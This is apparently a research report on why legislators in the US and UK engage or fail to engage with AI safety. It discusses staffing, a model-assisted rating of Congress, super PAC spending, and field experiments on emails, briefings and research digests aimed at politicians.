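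Congress has far more staff, but also more work for them. In testimony to a House committee, Noveck (2025) said that Congress receives more than 81 million communications a year, or about 150,000 for each member. Committee staffs are roughly 40% smaller than in 1980. In-house expertise at the three agencies that provide Congress with research, audits and cost estimates has fallen by 45% since the mid-1970s. Wilson (2026), who trains congressional staff, told another committee that at every session staff say they feel behind on AI and do not know what the rules allow them to do with it. Learning to use AI at work, however, would not necessarily help them judge a safety bill.

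Having few staff can limit what a member does about AI even when the member is well informed, because someone has to draft questions, find cosponsors and answer the letters that follow. If a study found that members with few staff know less and do less, that would not show that their lack of knowledge caused their inaction.

The House of Lords is an exception. Peers often have the least staff support, but this did not prevent their interest in AI safety, since four of the seven UK parliamentary entries on the subject identified for the winter of 2025–26 came from the Lords. Peers do not need to win elections or handle constituency casework, and many have specialist backgrounds, so any of these could explain their interest.

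### A rating of every member of Congress

The most ambitious attempt to measure what American legislators think about AI was posted on an online forum in January 2026. The author used two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for each legislator's public statements on AI and GPT-4o to score the legislators. The scores covered how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AGI), how much they worried about AI as a risk to humanity, and how far competition with China shaped their views. The author then compared these scores with a standard measure of political ideology.

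Claude found no substantial quotes from 151 members, or 28% of Congress. The author concluded that about 20 members, fewer than 4%, took AGI seriously. Party made no obvious difference to whether members took AGI seriously, but most of those most concerned about humanity's survival were Democrats. Members of both parties talked a great deal about China.

The author described the results as subjective and noisy, because members change their minds and language models give unreliable scores. A language model also wrote much of the code. The author checked many quotations and found only minor mistakes.

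The problems with interpretation are more serious. The rating covers what members have said in public, so a well-informed member who has said nothing looks the same as one who has never thought about AI. Some judgements also rest on very little evidence. The entry for Jill Tokuda relies on a few statements, including her question at the June 2025 hearing about loss of control. Eric Burlison is listed with a remark that AI will probably be among the century's most consequential technologies, which someone could say without believing that AGI is possible.

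The author also claimed that members who know the technology fear it, citing three members with technical backgrounds who are among those with the strongest views on AI safety. Bill Foster is a physicist who used neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a degree in computer science, and Don Beyer is studying for a master's in machine learning. But these three were picked from members already known to be worried, and testing the claim requires counting how many of all the technically trained members are worried. The author does not list Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in artificial intelligence. Congress has so few technically trained members that adding two or three like him would change the result.

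### Shared misunderstandings in the Senate

Legislators can also be confidently wrong. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* examines 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses at the six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. The study identifies three ideas that technology companies promoted and senators repeated:

- AI will bring enormous benefits. OpenAI's Sam Altman hoped that AI would one day help to cure cancer, but said that current systems could not yet do so. At the next hearing Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the qualification.
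- AI's development is inevitable. Blumenthal told the witnesses that he did not think a pause would happen, although he believed that superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away.
- American AI companies advance American values, and heavy regulation would help China.

The second idea matters most for AI safety, because a senator who considers a pause impossible has little reason to ask what one would involve. That belief would be an obstacle even for a member who understood the risks well.

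The evidence that senators took these ideas from industry is weaker. The order of events is consistent with it for the cancer example. But Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that the genie could not go back in the bottle, and the Nvidia executive whom the study quotes using the same image appeared at the third. Senators may have held such views for years, and they were not asked about this for the study. The study also describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but only eight of the 21 on its list are wholly from that industry, or 13 if people with partial or past ties are included.

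The study is openly critical of AI companies and holds that AI models copy patterns without learning or understanding anything, which many AI researchers dispute. By this standard, Blumenthal's belief that superhuman AI may be close is a sign that industry hype has misled him. The rating of Congress places Blumenthal among the 20 or so members who take AGI seriously, and counts this in his favour. Both judge legislators partly by whether they agree with a contested forecast, so neither is a neutral measure of knowledge.

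### Whether interest comes first

Knowledge and engagement could go together because interested members learn more. Beyer presumably cared about AI before he enrolled in a machine learning degree. If he now gives more speeches on AI than his colleagues, his studies may have improved the speeches, but a lack of knowledge had not held him back.

Foster understood neural networks decades before AI safety became a political subject, but he has said he became much more worried only in the last five years or so, as he considered how evolution produces deceptive strategies in living things. His early knowledge did not make him a campaigner, though it may have helped him recognise the significance of new evidence.

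García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians already interested in AI, but this was slow and reached few people. More members than expected then accepted unsolicited approaches. Some legislators with no record on AI will therefore listen to a briefing if offered one. ControlAI had no comparison group, so it can't tell whether the briefings led legislators to do anything about AI that they would not have done anyway.

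### Whether voters give legislators a reason to act

A member can understand the risks and still decide that other subjects matter more for re-election. ControlAI's methods suggest that knowledge alone is not enough to get members to engage. García Martínez brings opinion polls and press cuttings to meetings because parliamentarians are more likely to engage with a subject when they see that their constituents care about it.

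In the United States this incentive grew during 2026. In a November exit poll cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. The Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had all opposed data centres in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

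Some winners took the election result as a mandate to act. Representative Greg Casar called it an early tremor of a larger political earthquake over AI, and Senator Ed Markey promised technology executives many subpoenas (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026). But voters had many other reasons for their choices. In a survey of about 80,000 voters, most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue, and about four in ten wanted their vote to show opposition to President Trump (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

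Legislators act on what they believe voters want, so even a doubtful mandate can affect their behaviour. This mandate is mostly about data centres, which is a problem for AI safety. Still, Senator Jon Ossoff mentioned the risk of human extinction in his victory speech, so at least one successful politician thought the subject was safe to raise in front of his supporters.

The incentive account explains less of what legislators did in the months before the election. In May, 35 House members from both parties signed the letter about Mythos, which few voters would have noticed. In September, Casar cosponsored a ban on superintelligence, although data centres were already the better issue for winning votes. These members probably had their own reasons, such as curiosity, expertise or a committee role.

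### Party leaders, donors and industry

Even an informed legislator with supportive voters may be unable to get anything done, because others control most of the legislature's time. While members discussed their fears about AI at the April 2026 roundtable, colleagues elsewhere in the building were debating surveillance powers, the war with Iran and funding for homeland security, according to the Office of Rep. Min.

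Party leaders' control over legislation explains a lack of AI laws better than it explains a lack of interest in AI safety. A minister can block an MP's bill but cannot stop the MP from asking a written question about loss of control over AI, and a senator in the minority can still give a speech about it. If a member does neither, party leaders are unlikely to be the whole reason.

Money is another possible limit. In 2026 two networks of super PACs, American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light federal rules, and its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Public First supports stricter regulation, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's post-election report, when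 two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates it backed who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on the race of Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June, although the side supporting him spent nearly twice as much as the side opposing him. Many people took his loss as proof that the industry could punish its critics. Based on federal records, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, slightly less than the sum of the figures above. This was about 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Bores said the campaign against him had served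 to "elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

Leading the Future's high success rate is also less impressive because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge calculated that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general elections. According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, the network was more active in primaries, where it thought money would do more to shape candidates' approach to AI policy.

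Spending records cannot show how many legislators kept quiet to avoid being targeted as Bores was, because a group doesn't need to spend money against someone its threat has already silenced. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, argued that Leading the Future wanted to frighten lawmakers away from AI safety altogether, as quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The claim is plausible, but she offered no example of a member who backed down.

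Politicians backed by AI industry money do not always adopt the industry's positions. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he later endorsed state AI regulation that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, one of its main beneficiaries in Congress, called for federal guardrails. Separately, Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. The industry's spending may be more effective when it only needs to block a bill. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate.

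Companies can also influence legislators by supplying their information about AI. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* argues for independent expertise inside Congress so that members rely less on briefings and fellows from industry. MPs told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits. A briefing from someone outside the companies could therefore both inform legislators and reduce industry's influence over them.

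### Informed legislators who disagree

Some legislators understand the arguments about extinction or loss of control and reject them. They may think that AGI is far away, that companies exaggerate how powerful their products are in order to attract investment, or that losing a race with China would be more dangerous. García Martínez calls the suspicion about companies' motives fair, but responds that academics and former employees have given the same warnings.

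The rating of Congress lists 21 members as taking AGI seriously. Seven of them showed little concern about safety, and most of those seven talked mainly about beating China. Brief public remarks do not prove that they are well informed, but their position is consistent, since someone who expects AI to be extremely powerful has good reason to want their own country to have it first. Another briefing on how powerful AI could become might strengthen that view.

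About two-thirds of the lawmakers ControlAI briefed did not support its campaign. Some may have understood the case and found it weak, while others may have agreed but disliked the wording or avoided signing statements as a rule. Assuming they all need more information would be a mistake, and would make the claim that ignorance causes inaction impossible to disprove.

Informed disagreement can also lead to more engagement. Obernolte, whom the rating did not list, worked with Lori Trahan to write a draft law of nearly 270 pages on governing the most advanced models. A legislator can think extinction is very unlikely and still want developers to test for cyberattack capabilities or report accidents.

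### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Who should engage most | What a briefing should do if researchers assign it at random |
|---|---|---|
| Members lack information | Those who know most, whatever their earlier interests | Raise engagement across the chamber |
| Interest comes first | Those with an earlier interest in technology | Help mainly those who were already interested |
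| Voters give no reason to act | Peers, retiring members and those whose voters care about AI | Raise knowledge but produce little public action |
| Leaders, donors or industry set limits | Those who depend least on leaders and donors | Raise private interest and perhaps questions, but rarely bills |

Researchers have already run randomised trials of information on AI and other subjects, but to tell these explanations apart they would also need a better measure of knowledge than members' own confidence. They could use a short quiz on whether programmers write a language model's abilities line by line, what the AI Security Institute does, or what happened at Hugging Face in July 2026. Believers and sceptics who had followed the subject should give the same answers. Repeating the quiz a year later and recording each member's questions and speeches would show whether knowledge tended to rise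 before engagement or after it.

Researchers could also use retirements to test whether knowledge or incentives explain members' engagement. A member who decides not to stand again knows as much as before but no longer has to worry about voters or hostile super PACs. If retiring members start speaking more about AI safety than similar colleagues who are standing again, incentives were probably holding them back. To separate the influence of voters from that of donors, researchers could compare members in similar districts, some where AI groups spent money in the primaries and some where they didn't.

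Elections complicate all these comparisons by changing who the legislators are. Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote major AI laws in Colorado and California, won seats in the House in November 2026 with help from Public First. If Congress spends more time on AI safety in 2027, part of the increase may come from new members who arrived already interested and well informed.

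## The email experiment on AI policy with US state legislators

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes what appears to be the only field experiment so far on how to get legislators to engage with AI policy. In late 2021, the two researchers emailed almost every US state legislator about AI and recorded which offices responded. If legislators neglect AI mainly because they lack information, more of them should respond to an email offering expert information than to one that offers none.

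### Six versions of the email

The researchers worked with a partner they describe as a leading nonpartisan AI think tank. As Schiff and Schiff explain in an article for the London School of Economics (LSE), each of about 7,300 legislators' offices received one of six emails at random. Every version invited the office to a webinar for state legislators, which took place that December. The emails used three strategies for getting an office's interest:

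| Strategy | Content | Link to further material |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | A story about AI | The story |
| Expert information | Neutral, factual information about AI | A fact sheet |
| Background (the control) | Basic information about the think tank | The think tank's website |

The emails also differed in their issue frame. Some emphasised economic and geopolitical competition, and others AI's social and ethical effects. An office assigned a narrative might read about the growing rivalry between the US and China, or about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

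The experiment combines three strategies with two frames, which gives six emails. The researchers can use every office in both comparisons by pooling the two frames when they compare strategies and the three strategies when they compare frames. If the groups were equal in size, about 2,430 offices received each strategy and about 3,650 received each frame.

Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by clicks on the links, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. They preregistered the experiment.

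The control group also received an email, so the experiment measures the effect of different types of email, not the effect of contacting an office at all. Clicks are a slightly uneven measure, because readers may be more tempted to open a story or a fact sheet than an organisation's website, whatever they think of AI. Webinar registration is a fairer comparison, since every office received an invitation to the same event.

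### What the increases mean per thousand offices

Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control email, and narratives raised it by 34%, though an LSE article by Schiff and Schiff gives 30% for narratives. Schiff and Schiff had thought legislators might depend especially on technical information for a subject as complex as AI, and were surprised that narratives did just as well.

Both figures are relative increases, so their practical value depends on what share of control offices engaged. The table shows what they would mean in absolute terms at three hypothetical rates.

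| Control offices that engage, per 1,000 (hypothetical) | With expert information | With a narrative | Extra offices per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 13 | About 3 |
| 50 | 64 | 67 | 14 to 17 |
| 100 | 128 | 134 | 28 to 34 |

Even in the last row, 866 of every 1,000 offices that received a story would have done nothing the researchers could measure. As a rough comparison, the same researchers invited 7,355 state legislators to complete a survey on AI policy in December 2021, and 129 offices did so, or about 18 per 1,000 (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, *How New Issues Become Polarized*). Clicking a link takes much less effort than completing a survey, so the click rate in the email experiment was probably higher.

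The control rate also affects how strong the evidence is. At 10 per 1,000, about 24 control offices would have engaged, compared with about 31 of the offices that received expert information, and chance could easily produce a difference of seven. At 50 per 1,000, the numbers would be about 122 and 156, and chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in 20.

At that higher rate, narratives would have attracted only about seven more offices than expert information did. That difference is far too small to show that stories work better, but it does not prove that the two are equally effective. With groups of this size, either strategy could be about a fifth better than the other. The result gives campaigners no reason to replace a good fact sheet with a story, or a good story with a fact sheet.

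### Ethics and competition

Offices engaged as much with the ethical frame as with the economic one, and party made no difference. Schiff and Schiff had not expected this, because so much policy discussion treats AI as a tool of innovation. Schiff's study of Twitter found no clear sign that the public led Congress on AI ethics, but it measured what members posted, which may differ from the emails their offices will open.

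The survey results help explain why the ethical emails did well with both parties. Jacobson and colleagues asked legislators whether AI's benefits for innovation were tremendous and its risks manageable, or whether its social and ethical risks were a major concern. The second view was chosen by 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans. The gap between the parties was small, although respondents were probably more interested in AI than the average legislator, and Republicans were somewhat over-represented, at 65% of the sample compared with 54% of all state legislators.

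The partisan gap was much larger on specific uses of AI. In the same survey, 51% of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits. A Republican office could therefore click on the story of Robert Williams and still want the police to use facial recognition. Equal engagement shows that both parties will look at material on AI ethics, which is useful for an organisation seeking a first meeting, but it gives little indication of how either party would vote.

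### Which legislatures engaged more

Engagement with both stories and expert information was higher in more professional legislatures, which have more full-time staff and other resources. Some state legislatures, by contrast, meet for only about a month a year. Engagement was also higher in states with less experience of AI policy, and legislators whose states had not yet passed a law on AI were significantly more likely to respond.

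Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma in these results. Emails are a cheap way to inform legislators, but they are least effective in the legislatures that have the least information and probably need it most.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main results because the researchers could not assign legislators to states at random. Professional legislatures differ from part-time ones in many ways, and their engagement may be higher simply because someone is in the office to open the email. A December webinar may also have suited full-time legislators better than those with another job. If so, a campaigner could get more engagement from part-time legislators by choosing another month or telephoning them at home, without changing the message.

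Legislators in states without AI laws may have responded best because they wanted a starting point. Those who have already passed an AI law have probably met lobbyists and experts, and some may consider the subject dealt with. But fewer states now lack an AI law than at the time of the experiment. In 2024, 31 states enacted legislation or resolutions on AI, according to Lawfare. An organisation that sent the same emails today would reach fewer legislators of the kind who responded best in 2021.

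### From a click to a bill

The researchers could tell that someone in an office had clicked, but not whether it was the legislator, an aide or an intern. A click by an aide can still matter, because aides often draft questions and decide what the legislator reads, but it is weaker evidence that the legislator thought about AI. This uncertainty is probably greatest in the professional legislatures, where engagement was highest and members have the most staff.

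The experiment did not measure persuasion, although Schiff and Schiff write in their LSE article that narratives were "at least as persuasive as expert information". Someone could open a story about a wrongful arrest and find it unconvincing, or ignore the email while already agreeing with it. The article also suggests that stories help legislators learn about an issue quickly, but the experiment did not test what readers had learned.

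An email trial of this size would also be unlikely to detect an effect on legislation. If 50 of every 1,000 control offices engage, sending a narrative to 2,430 offices would lead about 41 more to engage. If one in 20 of those introduced a bill that it would not otherwise have introduced, there would be two extra bills. Legislators introduce AI bills for many other reasons, so two more among thousands of offices would be impossible to distinguish from chance, even if the effect was real and enough to justify sending the emails.

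Case studies can follow a story or an expert further into the legislative process, but they give much weaker evidence of cause. Jacobson and colleagues traced four AI measures that became law in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022. While Idaho legislators were considering a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial, a representative of the American Civil Liberties Union told them about a 2017 lawsuit over Medicaid decisions the state had made with the help of algorithms. This example interested legislators who had earlier opposed the bill. Supporters also dropped a requirement that the software be free from bias and asked only for transparency, and the bill passed unanimously.

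Expert evidence may have helped a Colorado bill to restrict facial recognition win Republican votes, but weaker opposition may have mattered more. In 2021 a bill on AI in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote after hearings with no academic witnesses. A year later six academics supported the facial recognition bill, and it attracted more Republican votes. But ten insurance associations had testified against the 2021 bill or sought major changes to it, while only two witnesses opposed the facial recognition bill.

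The Idaho case also complicates the experiment's finding that the ethical and economic frames did equally well. Talk of racial bias met opposition in committee, where the bill passed only narrowly, while the amended version, which dealt only with transparency, passed both chambers unanimously. Racial bias and transparency would both count as ethical themes, so an experiment that compares ethics with economics cannot detect a difference between them. Campaigners who rely on it may choose the right general theme and still lose the support of half the legislature by using a particular example.

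### Whether the result still holds

The emails went out about a year before ChatGPT's release, when AI was a new subject for most state legislators. States introduced nearly 150 AI bills from 2019 to 2022, according to Jacobson and colleagues. In 2025 alone they introduced 1,136, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* (2026). The two counts may use different definitions, but that can't explain so large an increase. An email about AI sent now lacks the novelty it had in 2021 and arrives among many others.

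The parties have also moved further apart on AI. Jacobson and colleagues argue that they agreed at first partly because the problem was vaguely defined, and that this agreement weakened as lobbying became better organised and legislators turned to stronger regulation. An email emphasising ethics, which interested both parties in 2021, might now seem partisan.

Legislators also have more reason to doubt who wrote an email. In 2020, before the Schiff experiment, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 35,000 advocacy letters to some 7,200 state legislators. People wrote some of the letters, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the others. The researchers compared how often offices replied, assuming that a busy legislator would ignore a message that was obviously from a machine. Response rates were virtually identical on gun control and health policy, according to Brookings' *How generative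 AI impacts democratic engagement*. On education, GPT-3's letters got more replies, but the difference was not statistically significant.

That trial tested letters written by AI, so it doesn't measure legislators' interest in AI policy. It does suggest that offices could not easily tell AI-written letters from constituents' letters, even when the model was one that is now very old. Offices that have learned this may trust all unsolicited email less. This could hurt a well-known think tank less than an unknown sender, or even help it, but the 2021 experiment used only one organisation, so it cannot show how much that organisation's reputation mattered.

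### Later experiments

No known study has replicated the email experiment, and Schiff's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists no replication among journal articles up to April 2026. Research on politicians and AI is limited in general. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, notes that relatively few studies have examined political elites.

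In the most similar later experiment, YouGov surveyed 117 British MPs in October 2024. For *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked the MPs to imagine a future in which Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO countries not to help. They randomly assigned each MP to read either an ambiguous warning or an explicit threat to use nuclear weapons. In one version of the explicit threat, an automated system could launch the weapons without further human intervention. Schwartz and Horowitz ran the same kind of experiment on two samples of the British public.

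MPs and the public found explicit nuclear threats more believable than ambiguous ones and were more willing to give in to them. Automation made the threats somewhat more credible or effective, though Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence inconsistent.

Their result on accidents is more relevant to AI safety. Members of the public were significantly more likely to expect accidental nuclear use when the system was automated, but MPs were not. This could mean that legislators worry less than their constituents about machines acting without human control. It could also be due to the small sample, because dividing 117 MPs among several versions leaves only a few dozen in each, and a difference that is clear among the public could easily go undetected. The experiment also cannot show what would lead MPs to spend time on AI, because it measured judgements about an imaginary crisis and the MPs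 had agreed to take a survey.

Neither experiment tested whether a warning about extinction or loss of control over AI gets a legislator's office to respond. The 2021 emails dealt with competition, facial recognition and similar subjects, which are part of AI policy but mostly outside AI safety. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Risk Communication for Public Mobilization* reports that when Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on the public, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Legislators may react differently, since part of their job is to consider unlikely disasters, but they may also worry about looking foolish.

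Researchers could test this by repeating the 2021 experiment with catastrophic risk as a third frame. That would require nine emails, with about 2,430 offices receiving each frame. If around 60 offices per 1,000 engaged, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about a third or more between two frames. It could miss a smaller disadvantage for catastrophic risk, even with every state legislator in the country included.

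## Trials of briefings, digests and researcher matching in other policy fields

The email experiment on AI policy measured clicks and webinar attendance. Trials in other policy fields have tracked which bills politicians cosponsored, how they voted and which policies they put into practice. These trials tested most of the methods proposed for raising legislators' attention to AI safety, but on subjects such as veterans' benefits, tax collection and public health.

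### Briefings on individual bills

In *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Adam Zelizer describes spending about a month briefing 76 members of an unnamed US state legislature on bills affecting military veterans. He was an intern for the legislature's Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group that had no say in the bills. For each legislator, he chose four of sixteen bills at random and provided a short report on each bill, setting out the current law, the problem, the proposed solution and the cost. One bill would have stopped military training courses from using up students' eligibility for a public scholarship. Zelizer told the legislators that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, and he did not discuss what other politicians or interest groups thought of them.

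Each legislator was briefed on four of the 16 bills, so Zelizer could compare how the same people treated bills with and without a briefing. The 76 legislators and 16 bills made 1,216 pairs, 304 of them with a briefing. His main outcome was cosponsorship, which means adding one's name to a colleague's bill. Legislators cosponsored the bill in 13.5% of pairs with a briefing and 8.1% of those without, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6).

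*How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018), the journal article on the trial, reports a 60% increase in cosponsorship over the baseline. The 76 meetings produced about 16 extra cosponsorships, or roughly one for every five meetings, with a confidence interval from about three to 29.

One bill had a serious drafting error, so the briefings on it were critical. The sponsor later corrected the error and the bill passed. Even so, legislators who had received the critical briefing were about 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it. The percentages imply that 16 of 21 briefed legislators voted for it, compared with 51 of the other 55. These numbers are small, and Zelizer picked out this bill only after the event, but if the effect is real, the briefing kept reducing support for the bill after the error was fixed.

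The flawed bill attracted 56 of the 115 cosponsorships in the trial, so including it understates the effect of briefings on the other bills. Without it, the rates would be about 3.6% without a briefing and 9.9% with one. The critical briefing makes it less likely that legislators signed bills merely because someone from the Veterans Caucus had visited them, since a visit should then have raised support for the flawed bill too.

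Briefings probably do more than tell legislators that a bill exists. Zelizer tested this by looking separately at the bills that reached the floor, which members would have heard of by the time they voted. Briefings raised cosponsorship by 5.8 points for these bills and 5.2 points for the rest.

The briefings seem to have worked mainly on legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills. At the average level of past agreement with the sponsor, a briefing raised cosponsorship from 5.1% to 10.7%, while at low levels it made little difference. Zelizer concludes that information can increase polarisation, because it helps likely supporters to act but does not persuade the rest. The difference between legislators is less certain than the main result, because the estimates were too imprecise to confirm it when he measured agreement only from earlier sessions.

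The conditions favoured a briefing. All 76 legislators agreed to meet Zelizer, and they had few other sources of information on veterans' issues. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and the legislature had closed its joint committee on veterans' affairs some years before. In the next two-year assembly, the median House member's cosponsorship of veterans bills fell from 12.5% to 4.7%.

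### Whether briefed legislators influence their colleagues

A briefing could also affect legislators who do not receive it, if those who do influence their colleagues. In what political scientists call cue-taking, a legislator who has not studied a bill follows a colleague who knows more about it. The evidence on how common this is had been contradictory. In the studies Zelizer reviews, legislators said cues mattered for between 40% and 75% of their votes, while an analysis of voting records put the figure at about 10%. Another study used the random assignment of office space in Congress and found no important effect.

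Zelizer repeated his trial the following year with 81 legislators and another sixteen bills. Most members shared an office suite with one or two colleagues, so he could measure cue-taking by checking whether briefing one member on a bill changed cosponsorship by a suitemate who had not been briefed on it. The two trials together gave 2,080 pairs of legislators and bills.

| Who received a briefing on the bill | Cosponsorship rate | Estimated effect, in percentage points (standard error) |
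|---|---|---|
| Neither the legislator nor an officemate | 10.4% | – |
| An officemate only | 19.1% | 3.5 (1.6) |
| The legislator only | 20.8% | 4.5 (1.9) |
| Both | 19.7% | 11.8 (2.9) |

The standard error measures how far off an estimate is likely to be by chance, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way. Popular bills happened to come up more often in the second trial's briefings. Zelizer adjusted for this, so most of the estimated effects are much smaller than the gaps between the rates.

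An officemate's briefing had 79% of the effect of a legislator's own, so for every ten cosponsorships from direct briefings, about eight more came through cues from officemates. That ratio is very uncertain because the effect of cues could plausibly be anywhere from just above zero to nearly seven points.

Zelizer also concludes that briefings and cues reinforce each other, because their combined effect of 11.8 points is larger than the sum of their separate effects. The evidence for this is weaker, because only 88 pairs had both, and their cosponsorship rate before adjustment was no higher than that of pairs with only a briefing.

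An officemate's briefing raised cosponsorship by 8.6 points for bills that reached the floor, but by only 0.3 points for bills that failed in committee. Legislators apparently ask colleagues for guidance only when they have to take a position.

Zelizer (2019) concludes in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* that "changing the mind of one person can lead others to follow". But no legislator in the study shared an office with a member of the other party, so influence between officemates could only have spread within parties. Zelizer also tested other connections, such as neighbouring desks on the chamber floor and similar districts. Those estimates were positive but far too imprecise to confirm an effect.

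Observational research suggests the same. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, reports that when a legislator joins a new committee mid-term, colleagues who usually cosponsor bills with that legislator start voting with them more often on the committee's subject. These colleagues seem to be following someone who has become better informed.

Another of Zelizer's trials suggests that discussing bills in a bipartisan group can build support across parties. Members of a bipartisan caucus of first-term legislators discussed randomly selected bills at their meetings. The discussions increased cosponsorship of those bills and votes for them, especially among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. Zelizer suggests that members had been wary of the other party's bills partly because they knew less about them.

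### Research findings for Brazilian mayors

Mayors can often implement a policy without a legislature's approval, so a trial with mayors can measure whether information changes policy itself. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) report two experiments they ran in Brazil with a confederation of thousands of municipal governments.

In one experiment, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would improve test scores in their own area. They could then give up some tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States in return for the results of a real study. On average they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36, by the researchers' rough conversion. After seeing the results, they moved their estimates about a third of the way towards the study's finding, though about a quarter did not change theirs.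 Studies with large samples changed the officials' estimates more than those with small samples, but whether a study came from the United States or a poorer country made no difference.

The other experiment took place at a national convention for 1,818 newly elected and re-elected mayors. Hjort and colleagues invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes on time. The instructor explained the research on these letters, showed a template and handed out a printed summary. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came.

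Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had received invitations phoned the municipalities. In the uninvited group, 31.7% of respondents said their municipality used reminders. Hjort and colleagues estimate that attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3. The 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points, so the evidence for an effect is moderate.

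The estimate applies to mayors who attended because of the invitation. Averaged over all invited mayors, the effect is about four percentage points, so about 40 more municipalities used reminders for every 1,000 mayors invited. This lower figure is more useful to an organisation planning a similar event, because the organisation cannot make anyone attend.

The information also reached local tax officials, who gave more accurate estimates of the letters' effect if their mayor had attended, even a year or two later. Mayors who could not stand for re-election were about as likely to attend as the others, and there was no clear sign that they were less likely to adopt the letters. This is weak evidence that politicians use information even when voters can't reward them for it, though the trial was too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

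Hjort and colleagues chose a cheap, simple policy that was not politically sensitive, and mayors had already told the researchers they wanted more tax revenue. The session may have worked partly by reminding mayors that the option existed. A recommendation with no research behind it might have worked as well, but the trial did not test this.

### Matching researchers with congressional offices

The Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a model that researchers at Pennsylvania State University have tested in the US Congress, starts with what legislative offices want to know, whereas briefings and sessions like these start with what the organiser wants to tell politicians. Its organisers find out what evidence offices need, prepare a network of researchers to respond quickly, and then help the offices and researchers work together over time (Green, Crowley and Scott, 2019, in *Proceedings from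 the 12th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*).

*Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes a pilot that matched researchers with ten congressional offices. The offices made 79 requests for evidence on children and young people, including written briefs, speakers and policy analysis. About eight requests per office is a sign of real demand, although offices that join a pilot are probably more interested in research than most.

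A randomised trial in Congress followed and was under way in 2019. According to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*, the trial showed that the model affected congressional policymakers' use of research evidence in legislation. The paper also claims that no earlier experiment had shown how to increase the use of evidence in policymaking. This overlooks the trial with Brazilian mayors, in which research findings appear to have changed policy.

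Legislators' use of research is difficult to measure. Long, Green and colleagues (2020), in *Proceedings from the 13th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, describe two tools for measuring it in Congress: a survey, which they gave to 80 congressional staff, and a method for coding the text of bills. Staff may exaggerate how much they value research when researchers ask them. A bill can also call for an "evidence-based" programme even if its drafters read no evidence, and research language does not make a bill more likely to pass.

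Hoelscher, van den Berg and colleagues adapted the model for Texas and reported an initial evaluation in *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy* (2024). The evaluation covers the adaptation, legislators' public health priorities, and researchers' knowledge of policy and confidence in dealing with it, so it cannot show whether legislators behaved differently.

### Emailed digests

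Digests are much cheaper than meetings, and researchers can test them on thousands of legislators at once. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) tested them on state legislators on health committees during the COVID-19 pandemic. They emailed research summaries to 3,034 legislators and their staff, and sent nothing to 1,016 others. Each office received up to 75 emails in about a year, on subjects such as mask wearing, violence and drug use. The topics came partly from questions that legislative staff had asked. The emails went out under the names of the researchers who had written the summaries, who also answered any replies.

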